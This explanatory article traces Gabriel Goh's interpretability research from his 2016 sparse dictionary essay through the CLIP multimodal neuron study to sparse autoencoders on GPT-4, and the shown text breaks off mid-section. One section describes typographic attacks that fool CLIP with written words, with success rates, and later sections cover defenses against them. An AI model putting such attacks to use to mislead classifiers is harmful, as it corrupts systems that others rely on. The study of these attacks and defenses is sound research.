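# Gabriel Goh's interpretability work, from single neurons to sparse features

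## Goh's 2016 proposal that activations are sums of a few meaningful parts

Gabriel Goh is a researcher at OpenAI who has worked on image generation and on interpretability, which means working out what a trained neural network is computing. He came to both from applied mathematics, with a 2017 doctorate from the University of California, Davis, and a dissertation on optimization under Michael Friedlander (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Gabriel Goh*). In the same year the online journal Distill published his *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article about a standard way of speeding up training. He had joined OpenAI by August 2019, when *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a short comment on another group's paper, listed the company as his affiliation. ML Anthology's *Goh, Gabriel* lists several papers from 2020 and 2021 on circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out a recognizable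 computation), as well as the 2021 papers behind CLIP, an image model, and behind an early text-to-image generator. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese version of a December 2025 product announcement, credits him as research lead for the new ChatGPT image model. The forum notice *Livestream starting now* (2026) names him, without a title, among the people who presented its successor with Sam Altman on 21 April 2026.

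Goh's 2016 essay was about sparse features, five years before his 2021 study of single neurons in CLIP. It doesn't fit the usual history of interpretability, in which the field moved from single neurons to sparse features. The CLIP study and a 2024 GPT-4 paper he advised on fit that history well enough.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. Each unit in a layer is a neuron, which outputs a single number for a given input. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer, written in order, form its activation vector. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers should mean. They are a by-product of training the network to produce the right final output.

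A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "smiling" or "French text". Features would be easiest to study if each had its own neuron, but a network can also represent a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. The more of the feature there is in the input, the further the activation vector moves in that direction. Each neuron then takes part in several patterns and responds to several unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They use the term superposition for when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions.

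Two neurons are enough to show it. Suppose a two-neuron layer has to hold three features of a face: smiling, sunglasses and a beard. Two numbers leave no room for three directions at right angles, so the best available spacing is 120 degrees apart:

- smiling: a1 = (1, 0)
- sunglasses: a2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- beard: a3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1's activation rises for a smile and falls half as much for either sunglasses or a beard. Neuron 2's rises for sunglasses and falls for a beard, so neither neuron has a meaning of its own. To look for a feature, a researcher has to use both neurons by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results).

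| What is in the face | Activation vector | Dot product with a1 | with a2 | with a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Smiling and sunglasses, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only sunglasses are present, the dot product with a2 is 2, the true strength, and the other two dot products are negative. When two features are present, their directions interfere. Smiling and sunglasses still have the largest dot products, but each is half the feature's real strength. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is also exactly a3 with its sign reversed, so "minus one beard" describes it just as accurately and with fewer terms. If strengths can never be negative and no more than two features occur together, smiling plus sunglasses is the only possible answer. When all three features are equally active,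 their vectors cancel and the layer's output is the same as for a face with none of them, so no method can tell the two cases apart from that output.

So superposition works only while few features are active at a time, which is what "sparse" means here. According to the mathematics of sparse recovery, if a layer has to represent n possible features, with at most k active for any one input, the number of neurons it needs grows roughly as k log(n/k), up to a constant factor. With k = 10, k log(n/k) is about 69 for ten thousand features (using natural logarithms) and about 115 for a million, so a hundred times as many features requires only two-thirds more neurons. This result requires the features' directions to differ enough from one another, as randomly chosen ones usually do in a large layer. Recovering the features generally takes a small search, rather than the single dot product used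 in the sunglasses example.

### From a smile vector to a dictionary

Goh's *Decoding The Thought Vector*, which he posted on his website in 2016, applied this mathematics to networks that other people had built. He studied only networks with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph, into an activation vector that is typically much shorter, and the decoder turns that vector into an output. In principle, the compression should force the encoder to keep the variations that matter and drop the noise. Geoffrey Hinton had named the activation vector a "thought vector", and Goh, who considered the name good marketing, borrowed it for his title.

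Goh started from a technique that Tom White had described for networks that encode and rebuild pictures of faces. Someone picks out a few photographs of smiling people by hand, runs each through the encoder, and averages the resulting vectors. Adding this "smile vector" to the vector of another face makes the decoder draw that face smiling. Decoded alone, the smile vector gives a generic face on a grey background with an exaggerated, toothy grin. Goh took the grey as a clue that the vector does not depend on background color. He also noticed that the face looked vaguely feminine, which hints at a weakness in the technique, since an average keeps whatever else the chosen photographs have in common.

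If one direction means "smile" and others mean other things, Goh reasoned, it is a small leap to suppose that the whole vector is nothing but a sum of such directions. He called the directions atoms. In symbols, an activation vector x is approximately

x ≈ s1·a1 + s2·a2 + … + sn·an,

where the a's are the atoms, the s's are their strengths, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input. A photograph of a man with short hair and sunglasses would be the atom for a man, plus one for short hair, plus one for sunglasses. Goh compared this to a tagging system. The list of possible tags can be very long, each picture carries only a few, and most of the information lies in which tags a picture has, with the exact strengths mattering less. He headed this part of the essay "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", and the individual neurons have no role in it. The numbers in x mean nothing until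 someone has worked out the atoms behind them.

Arora and colleagues had already found sparse structure in word2vec, a shallow system that assigns a vector to each word, and Goh conjectured that deep networks have it too. He wanted to decode networks that had already been trained, whereas two other methods of the time, InfoGAN and the β-VAE, changed the training so that a network's units would be easier to interpret. White's recipe requires a person to choose what to look for, such as smiles, but Goh's method would produce the whole list of atoms without anyone naming them beforehand.

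Finding such a list is the problem of dictionary learning, and the "dictionary" is the full set of atoms. Dictionary learning builds on sparse coding, which Larochelle (2012) defines in the lecture slides *Sparse coding* as finding for each input a representation that has many zeros and still allows a good reconstruction. The atoms and their strengths are both unknown, but either would be easy to estimate given the other. Goh used an existing algorithm, k-SVD, that alternates between estimating the two. It starts from a large collection of activation vectors and a rough first guess at the dictionary, with every atom scaled to length 1, and then proceeds as follows.

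1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a sparse code for each activation vector by a greedy search, orthogonal matching pursuit. Choose the atom whose dot product with the vector is largest in size, ignoring the sign. Fit its strength and subtract its contribution. Choose the atom that best matches what is left over, refit the strengths of all the atoms chosen so far, and subtract again. Stop when the permitted number of atoms has been reached.
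2. Hold the choice of atoms fixed and improve the dictionary one atom at a time. For a given atom, collect all the vectors whose codes include it, and work out what the other atoms fail to explain in them. Replace the atom with the single direction that accounts for as much of this remainder as possible, and adjust its strengths to match. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, finds that direction and gives the method the second half of its name.
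3. Go back to step 1, and continue until the reconstructions stop improving.

Once the dictionary stops changing, step 1 alone decomposes any activation vector, including those from pictures not used to learn it.

Both steps are shortcuts, and neither guarantees the best answer. In the two-neuron layer, the greedy search correctly decomposes the vector for sunglasses alone by picking a2 at strength 2, which leaves no remainder. Given the vector for smiling plus sunglasses, however, it compares dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and picks the beard at strength −1 because that dot product has the largest absolute value. This reconstructs the vector perfectly but gives the wrong interpretation. Collisions this severe are less likely in a large layer with well-separated atoms, but low reconstruction error alone doesn't prove that the atoms are the features the network uses.

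### Faces

Goh first tried the method on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed vector. The model, designed by Lamb and colleagues, was trained on CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

Goh rebuilt faces from their atoms, allowing one more atom each time. The early atoms gave a rough, generic face, and later ones added the local detail that made the person recognizable, a process he compared to how an artist works. Some of the plainer faces needed very few atoms for a decent likeness, so he could show what each atom added.

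He then added single atoms to the vectors of other faces, as White had done with the smile. Some changed the angle of the head, others the lighting, the expression, or facial hair and accessories. Goh had expected those, but not the atoms for the shape of the face or the large number that affected only foreheads and hair. For most atoms, positive and negative amounts each produced a distinct picture. He also ran the search in reverse to find training photographs that contained a given atom. The search returned faces with strong light from the front for one atom, people in sunglasses for another, and people Goh described as heavy metal fans for a third.

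The photographs that contain an atom show what it occurs with, and adding the atom to an unrelated face shows how it changes the output. An atom that passes both checks is unlikely to be an accident. But Goh also made the broader claim that "each vector in the dictionary has meaning", and his only evidence for it is a gallery of atoms he picked and named himself. He doesn't report how many atoms in the dictionary a second person could name, or compare the gallery with similar ones for single neurons or randomly chosen directions.

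### Captions

The other network was NeuralTalk2, which writes captions for photographs. An image-recognition network turns the picture into an activation vector, and a language network turns the vector into a sentence. The captions often left out an object that was plainly in the picture but did not fit the rest of the scene, and Goh thought decomposing the vector might show where the object was lost. To his surprise, the decomposition needed only a few atoms per picture.

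The language network can produce many sentences with different probabilities, so Goh sampled several captions and drew them as a tree, with thicker branches for likelier words. He labelled each atom himself and illustrated it with other photographs containing that atom.

For a picture captioned "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen", the method returned atoms that Goh labelled "dog", "woman at counter", "woman in front of cake" and "holding a cat". Goh's text describes the animal as a dog, so one atom had the right animal even though the caption had the wrong one. For a street scene, the method returned "black and white picture" and "man with an umbrella".

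NeuralTalk2 captioned a photograph of a keyboard with some Lego figures "a group of four different types of computer equipment", with no mention of the toys. The decomposition contained an atom for keyboards and another that Goh labelled "skateboarder", which also appeared in photographs of people on skateboards. Goh thought the encoder had represented the figures as little people on boards, and the language network had then left them out because it could not fit skateboarders and a keyboard into one sentence. He found the same pattern in a photograph of a man in a suit, where the decomposition contained atoms for "tie" and "scissors" but the caption mentioned only the tie.

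If Goh was right, the encoder had registered the object and the omission came later. Nobody could have learned this from the caption, which is why reading activations is useful in practice. But his evidence is weaker than it looks. Orthogonal matching pursuit keeps adding atoms up to the number it is allowed, whether or not they correspond to anything in the picture. In the street scene, Goh left out two other atoms with small weights because he judged them to be misclassifications. An atom for skateboarders in a picture without skateboarders might be another misclassification. One could test this by subtracting the atom and seeing whether the likely captions change, or by counting how often the atom appears with and without small human figures across thousands of pictures. The essay reports neither test, nor any other quantitative one.

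Goh also mixed atoms and looked at the sentences the network produced. Blending the vectors of two unrelated sentences seldom produced a sentence about both. The output was usually about one of them, and it switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed. When he combined an atom for statues with one for snowboarding, hoping for a statue of a man on a snowboard, he got "a statue of a man riding a horse". He attributed this to the training data, which had no statues on snowboards, and suggested that the language network's resistance to odd combinations was a kind of common sense that made it less creative. The result also limits how well a list of atoms can explain a network's behavior, because even where the activation vector is a simple sum, the decoder's output is not the sum of what the separate atoms would produce.

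Some atoms acted as modifiers. One stood for "a group of", and a similar one seemed to count up to four. It also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh wrote that he did not understand why.

One difference between the two networks did have an explanation. The atoms for faces had a meaning at both positive and negative strengths, while those for captions had one almost only at positive strengths. NeuralTalk2's vector comes from a function that never outputs a negative number, so the decoder was never trained on negative vectors, and atoms could add to one another but not cancel. The ban on negative strengths likewise ruled out the phantom beard in the two-neuron layer.

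### What Goh left open

Goh ended the essay by asking why such structure should exist and how a decoder uses it. He had a partial answer to the second question. Under the right conditions, finding the atoms in a vector is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, and Gregor and colleagues had suggested that a decoder might carry out something like one round of a sparse coding algorithm. Goh thought one could test this by checking whether particular groups of decoder neurons became active together with particular atoms. He added that one could perhaps even read the dictionary directly off the decoder.

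Goh did not know where the structure came from. He asked whether it came from the data or from particular designs, such as networks whose neurons cannot output negative values. He also asked whether training had discovered it or the networks' designers had built sparsity in without noticing. He did not know whether it exists at every layer or only at the narrow point between an encoder and a decoder.

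The most important question was whether sparse coding is the true model of the data or just an approximation to how the network represents it. Finding a dictionary with k-SVD does not settle this, because the algorithm returns one for any collection of vectors. The researcher chooses how many atoms there are and how many may be active, and k-SVD looks for the best fit within those limits. If activations really are sums of a few features, different reasonable settings should produce much the same atoms. Otherwise the atoms will change with the settings, and the "skateboarder" atom belongs to just one of several convenient ways to divide up the vector. Goh reported only one dictionary for each network, so his results don't show how much the atoms depend on the settings.

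## Single neurons in CLIP and what they could not explain

In 2020, four years after his essay on atoms, Goh was part of an OpenAI team that studied networks one neuron at a time. Chris Olah led the program, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out its aims. The team wanted to do for neural networks what the microscope had done for biology, by tracing individual neurons and the weights between them (the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another). Olah wrote most of the text. Goh, one of the six authors, had worked out how several neurons operate and had discovered the first of the team's "motifs", wiring patterns that recur within a network. In the motif he discovered, negative weights make a neuron more specialized.

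### The circuits program

Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They called the claims speculative and modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

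Their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Both photographs and artificial images of such curves activated them. When the team rotated a picture, one detector's activation fell and the activation of the detector for the next angle rose. The weights leading into a detector were laid out along a curve, and when the team set weights by hand to follow this design, the resulting detector behaved much like the original. Goh's 2016 essay had no evidence as thorough for any of its atoms. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal, because it consisted of curve detectors and a few other simple features that had turned up in several networks.

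Although the first claim is about directions, the team often found single neurons the most helpful to examine, and many of those were polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible links between features, which researchers cannot consider separately. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda".

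One circuit gave the team a clue about how such neurons arise. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They hoped that someone could "unfold" a network so that every feature had its own neuron, but they offered no method.

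### CLIP and the people who studied it

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, consists of one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on images and captions from the internet brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To sort photographs into new categories, a user writes a short description of each category and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Captions mention people, places and moods as well as objects, so matching images to them takes a fair amount of general cultural knowledge.

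In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image side of CLIP. They concentrated on the about 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized version of the model. Goh led the research and first discovered the multimodal neurons of the title, which respond to photographs, drawings and written words on the same subject. He also sketched out the paper and built many of the tools.

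Readers might credit Goh with ideas that came from other members of the team. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed attacking it with written words. Chelsea Voss carried out those attacks. Nick Cammarata compared CLIP's neurons with neurons in the human brain and labelled more than 1,500 images. Olah worked with Goh on the framing and wrote the part about neurons for regions of the world.

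### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most, called its dataset examples. They show what the neuron responds to in practice, but a photograph contains many things, and any of them might be causing the activation.

Feature visualization avoids this problem by generating a new image. The program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, so everything in the final image is there because it helped increase that activation. The method works badly for a neuron with several facets, such as one that responds to both a person's face and their written name. The program then either draws the facets on top of each other, which makes no sense to a viewer, or draws only one of them.

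Goh's faceted feature visualization lets the researcher choose the facet. The researcher collects images on a theme, such as faces or logos, and trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell them from ordinary images by the activations in a lower layer. The program then looks for the image x that maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the lower layer's activation vector, f is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, and w holds the probe's weights. The first term is the neuron's activation. The second uses ⊙, entry-by-entry multiplication, to multiply each lower activation by the neuron's sensitivity to it. The product estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron, and w gives more weight to contributions that fit the theme. A simpler formula, with wᵀg(x) as its second term, would also favor faces that don't affect the neuron. Goh's version gave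 much better pictures, but it can only reveal a facet if someone thinks of the right theme.

Dataset examples and visualizations mostly show a neuron's strongest responses, which are rare. To cover the rest, the team divided a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals, sampled the same number of images from each, and had a person sort the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. They labelled more than 400 images this way for one of the Africa neurons. Its strongest activations came from flags and country names, which on their own would have suggested a neuron about countries, but its medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent.

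These plots show what is in the images at each level of activation, but not how many images of a subject the neuron misses, because those are hard to pick out among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

### What the neurons responded to

The best-known example is the Spider-Man neuron, which Michael Petrov and Goh found among the dataset examples. It responds to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had found a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. The person detector the team chose from InceptionV1 for comparison responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

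The team studied a Donald Trump neuron in the most detail and labelled about 650 images for it. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. At lower levels, it also responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Images about black and gay rights gave negative activations. The sample had only four of these, so the team found twenty more through an image search, and they also gave negative activations, roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The neuron's response therefore tracks how closely people associate a subject with Trump, rather than simply detecting him.

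To see how typical such neurons are, the team classified a sample of 50. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had facets that made sense, and 6% remained unexplained. The sample is small, and the team proposing the idea also decided what counted as interpretable. They also reported that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but only as their impression. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) attributed a different claim to Goh, that most of CLIP's neurons show evidence of multimodality. The sample of 50 doesn't establish this claim, because a neuron can be interpretable without being multimodal.

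In its post about the study, OpenAI listed some disturbing neurons, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and another that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that inspecting neurons could reveal such associations before a system goes into use, and it released visualizations and dataset examples for every neuron in the mid-sized model.

### Sums of neurons

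Even a good description of each neuron would not explain how CLIP uses them. Goh and colleagues first tried a simple classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They deliberately limited it to a few neurons per category, about three on average. Its top five guesses included the right category for 56.4% of the images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. The weights often made sense. For example, a neuron for string instruments counted in favor of guitars, violins and banjos.

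They then asked how CLIP matches images to words for emotions, which far outnumber its emotion neurons. If one ignores where things are in the image, the score for an image and a text is roughly

xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x lists the activations of the image neurons, t is the text's vector, and W is a matrix fixed by training. For a given text, Wt is then a list of weights, one for each image neuron. The team calculated these lists for phrases such as "I am feeling bored" and searched for the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. "Bored" came out as relaxed + grumpy, "surprised" as celebration + shock, and "intimate" as soft smile + heart − sick. Less innocently, "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture.

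Goh's tools for breaking concepts into parts made the analysis possible, and the sums resemble those in his 2016 essay, except that here the parts had to be neurons. The published sums are tidier than the raw results because the team removed by hand the neurons that respond to bigrams, or pairs of adjacent letters or words. But the team also tested the sums. They artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each while the network processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up.

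### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might make the network misclassify it. Goh and colleagues first tried this with handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. To measure the effect, they wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the target category became the network's first choice. Photographs already classified that way did not count. When "pizza" was written all over a photograph of a chihuahua, the network assigned a probability of 83.7% to pizza. The table gives results for classifiers trained on CLIP's activations.

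| Target category | Text written on the image | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found "shark" by trying the names of categories one after another, but the other three attacks came from looking at neurons. For instance, one neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The descriptions of the neurons thus led to correct predictions about the output, including for words that don't name the target. This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but writing on a photograph also changes many other activations. One would have to repeat the attack with the piggy-bank neuron switched off to know how much of the effect passes through it.

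### Where single neurons fell short

CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighborhood. But OpenAI reported looking hard for a San Francisco neuron without finding one. The city also did not break down neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city". The information had to be somewhere in the activations, and OpenAI suggested that it might be a direction or some more complicated shape.

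Like San Francisco, the vast majority of the people CLIP recognizes have no dedicated neuron, and CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. Which subjects get a neuron also varies between versions of CLIP. Every version the team examined had neurons for Trump and Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to group it with Europe. This variation fits badly with the third claim of *Zoom In* if features are single neurons. It is less of a problem if features are directions, because two networks could then represent the same feature even if one of them has no neuron for it.

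The polysemantic neurons in CLIP often had meanings that looked connected by spelling, as in one neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" and did not rule out that the similar spellings were a coincidence. They suggested that the neurons might be left over from an early stage of training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or that the words might still be hard to distinguish in some cases. They also mentioned superposition, but gave no test that would decide between these explanations.

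### Later tests of neurons and sparse features

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) later found more polysemanticity in a different network. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, they studied a version of CLIP built as a transformer, in which components called attention heads move information between parts of the image. Switching off one neuron in this network reveals little because other neurons compensate, so they calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through the later attention heads. Each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction described it well.

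They could write that direction as a sum of texts because CLIP maps images and texts into the same vector space. To find the texts, they used orthogonal matching pursuit, as Goh had in 2016. One neuron's sum included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Finding several texts this way does not prove that a neuron has several meanings, but the images on which the neurons had their largest effects also showed unrelated things, such as cars and boats.

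Gandelsman and colleagues also used the overlaps to make misleading pictures. To make CLIP mistake one animal for another, they took words that the relevant neurons wrongly linked to the second animal and had an image generator draw the first among the things those words named. CLIP made this mistake on about 23% of the pictures for dogs and deer, and on 5% to 8% for four other pairs. With randomly chosen neurons, the rate was at most 1.3%.

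If neurons mix meanings, a sparse autoencoder might separate those meanings. This small network rebuilds an activation vector from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned units up to see which words CLIP would then match to the image. In a sample of a quarter of the units in one layer, neurons could steer CLIP toward about 50 of 5,000 words, and latents toward about 550. But the autoencoder had 64 times as many units as the layer, so the neurons reached more words per unit. The share of units that could steer the output was similar for both, at 10–15%.

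*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a fairer comparison because its autoencoder has as many latents as there are neurons. The paper scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, as judged by a separate image network. People asked to pick the more focused of two sets of images agreed with the score 79% of the time. About 90% of the latents scored better than the original neurons, so sparsity helps even without extra units. With 50 active latents per image, the autoencoder captured 74.9% of the variation in the activations. Allowing only one made the latents more focused but reduced this to 31.3%.

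Results also depend on where and how one measures. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on both image and text vectors. Their similarity score for images barely rose, from 0.113 for CLIP's own units to 0.120 for the autoencoder's latents, and for texts it fell from 0.451 to 0.244.

Researchers have since used typographic attacks as a practical test of which parts of a network are worth identifying. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the reading of text to a few attention heads in the second half of the network. They switched these heads off, which in the smallest model meant 6 of 144. Across five models, this raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading words by 13 to 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary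 ones by about one point at worst. The resulting models, which they call "dyslexic", are worse at reading text, so the defense suits only uses that don't require it.

Joseph and colleagues switched off latents instead. Accuracy on three collections of attacked photographs rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. They had to switch off 495 latents to do this, so written text is not a single feature in this dictionary either.

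Work from 2026 combines the two approaches. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) learned a separate set of latents for each attention head and used them to find the heads that mainly deal with text. Shifting those heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), adjusting whole circuits cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%.

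The attacks still work on current vision-language models, and outsiders can't inspect the internals of many of these models. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) developed a defense that doesn't need this access. It finds the text in an image that is likely to affect the model's answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the resulting answers agree. In tests on four models, it had a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%.

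## From neurons to sparse autoencoders in GPT-4

In the CLIP study, people sorted hundreds of images by hand to understand a single neuron. Nobody could do that for every neuron in a language model, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. Goh was one of the ten authors.

### Explaining neurons automatically

GPT-4 read passages that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, along with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). It then wrote a short explanation of the neuron, such as "days of the week". Another copy of GPT-4 used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on further passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

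OpenAI's post of the same title gives the results for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Polysemantic neurons are one likely reason, since no short explanation fits them.

The team also tried explaining directions, starting from random ones and repeatedly adjusting each to fit its latest explanation better. In layer 10, these directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to the lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). The comparison favors the directions because the procedure adjusted them to raise this score, and it doesn't show that the network uses them.

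Even explanations with high scores were often inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases it responded to fit the explanation. The score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when a random passage contains "2001". Huang and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with those from other inputs, and found no evidence that the model's outputs changed as the explanations implied.

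Goh is credited with suggesting a sparse activation function for experiments that Jeff Wu carried out. An activation function is the rule that turns a neuron's combined input into its output, and a sparse one leaves most neurons at zero. OpenAI reported that training models with different activation functions improved the explanation scores. This raised the possibility of building networks whose neurons are easier to interpret.

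### When a network stores more features than it has neurons

A year earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had shown how features and neurons can come apart during training. They used tiny networks and artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. An input x lists the strengths of the features. The network compresses it into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

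h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Errors on important features count for more in training.

With five features and only two numbers in h, what the network stored depended on how often the features occurred. When they were almost always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored additional features as overlapping directions. In a larger version with 20 features and five numbers, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complicated arrangements as the features became rarer.

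The same network without the ReLU never did this. The ReLU can discard small amounts of interference between overlapping features, especially with a negative b. In the three-vector example, when only sunglasses are present, the dot products with the other two directions are both −1, and a ReLU would set them to zero.

Goh had asked in 2016 where sparse structure comes from. In this case, ordinary training produced it from rare features and a simple nonlinearity, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

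### The first sparse autoencoders on language models

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to train networks without it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described trying this at Anthropic, even with only one neuron allowed to be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic because responding to several features can give a lower loss. Suppose each of four equally common features, A to D, is followed by a different token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

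Bricken and colleagues instead left the network as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards, as Goh had done. They tried several classic dictionary learning methods but settled on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might recover features that the network cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers. The same worry applies to the k-SVD dictionaries in Goh's essay.

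Their language model had a single layer of 512 neurons, from which the main autoencoder extracted 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it. The team picked this example because a computer can easily detect Arabic script, and most features are harder to verify.

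Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied small models with several layers. They applied the automated scoring of Bills and colleagues to 150 features from each of several methods. The autoencoder's features scored higher on average than single units, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical techniques. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The scores were modest. The first five features listed for one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

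### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to GPT-4. Their activation vectors came from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, at a point five-sixths of the way through the network. They compared their design with the older one, in which an encoder computes the latents z from an activation vector x, and a decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂:

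z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are matrices and the b's are constants, all learned in training. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent and plays the part of an atom in Goh's dictionary. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents times a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small.

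The three-vector example shows by how much. Take a face with only sunglasses, at a true strength of 2, and let the decoder's directions be a1, a2 and a3, all of length 1. If the sunglasses latent has the value s and the others are zero, the loss is

(2 − s)² + λs.

The loss is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the minimum is at s = 1.8, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The correct value of 2 gives a perfect reconstruction but a higher loss of 0.80, so training moves s toward 1.8 instead.

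TopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly:

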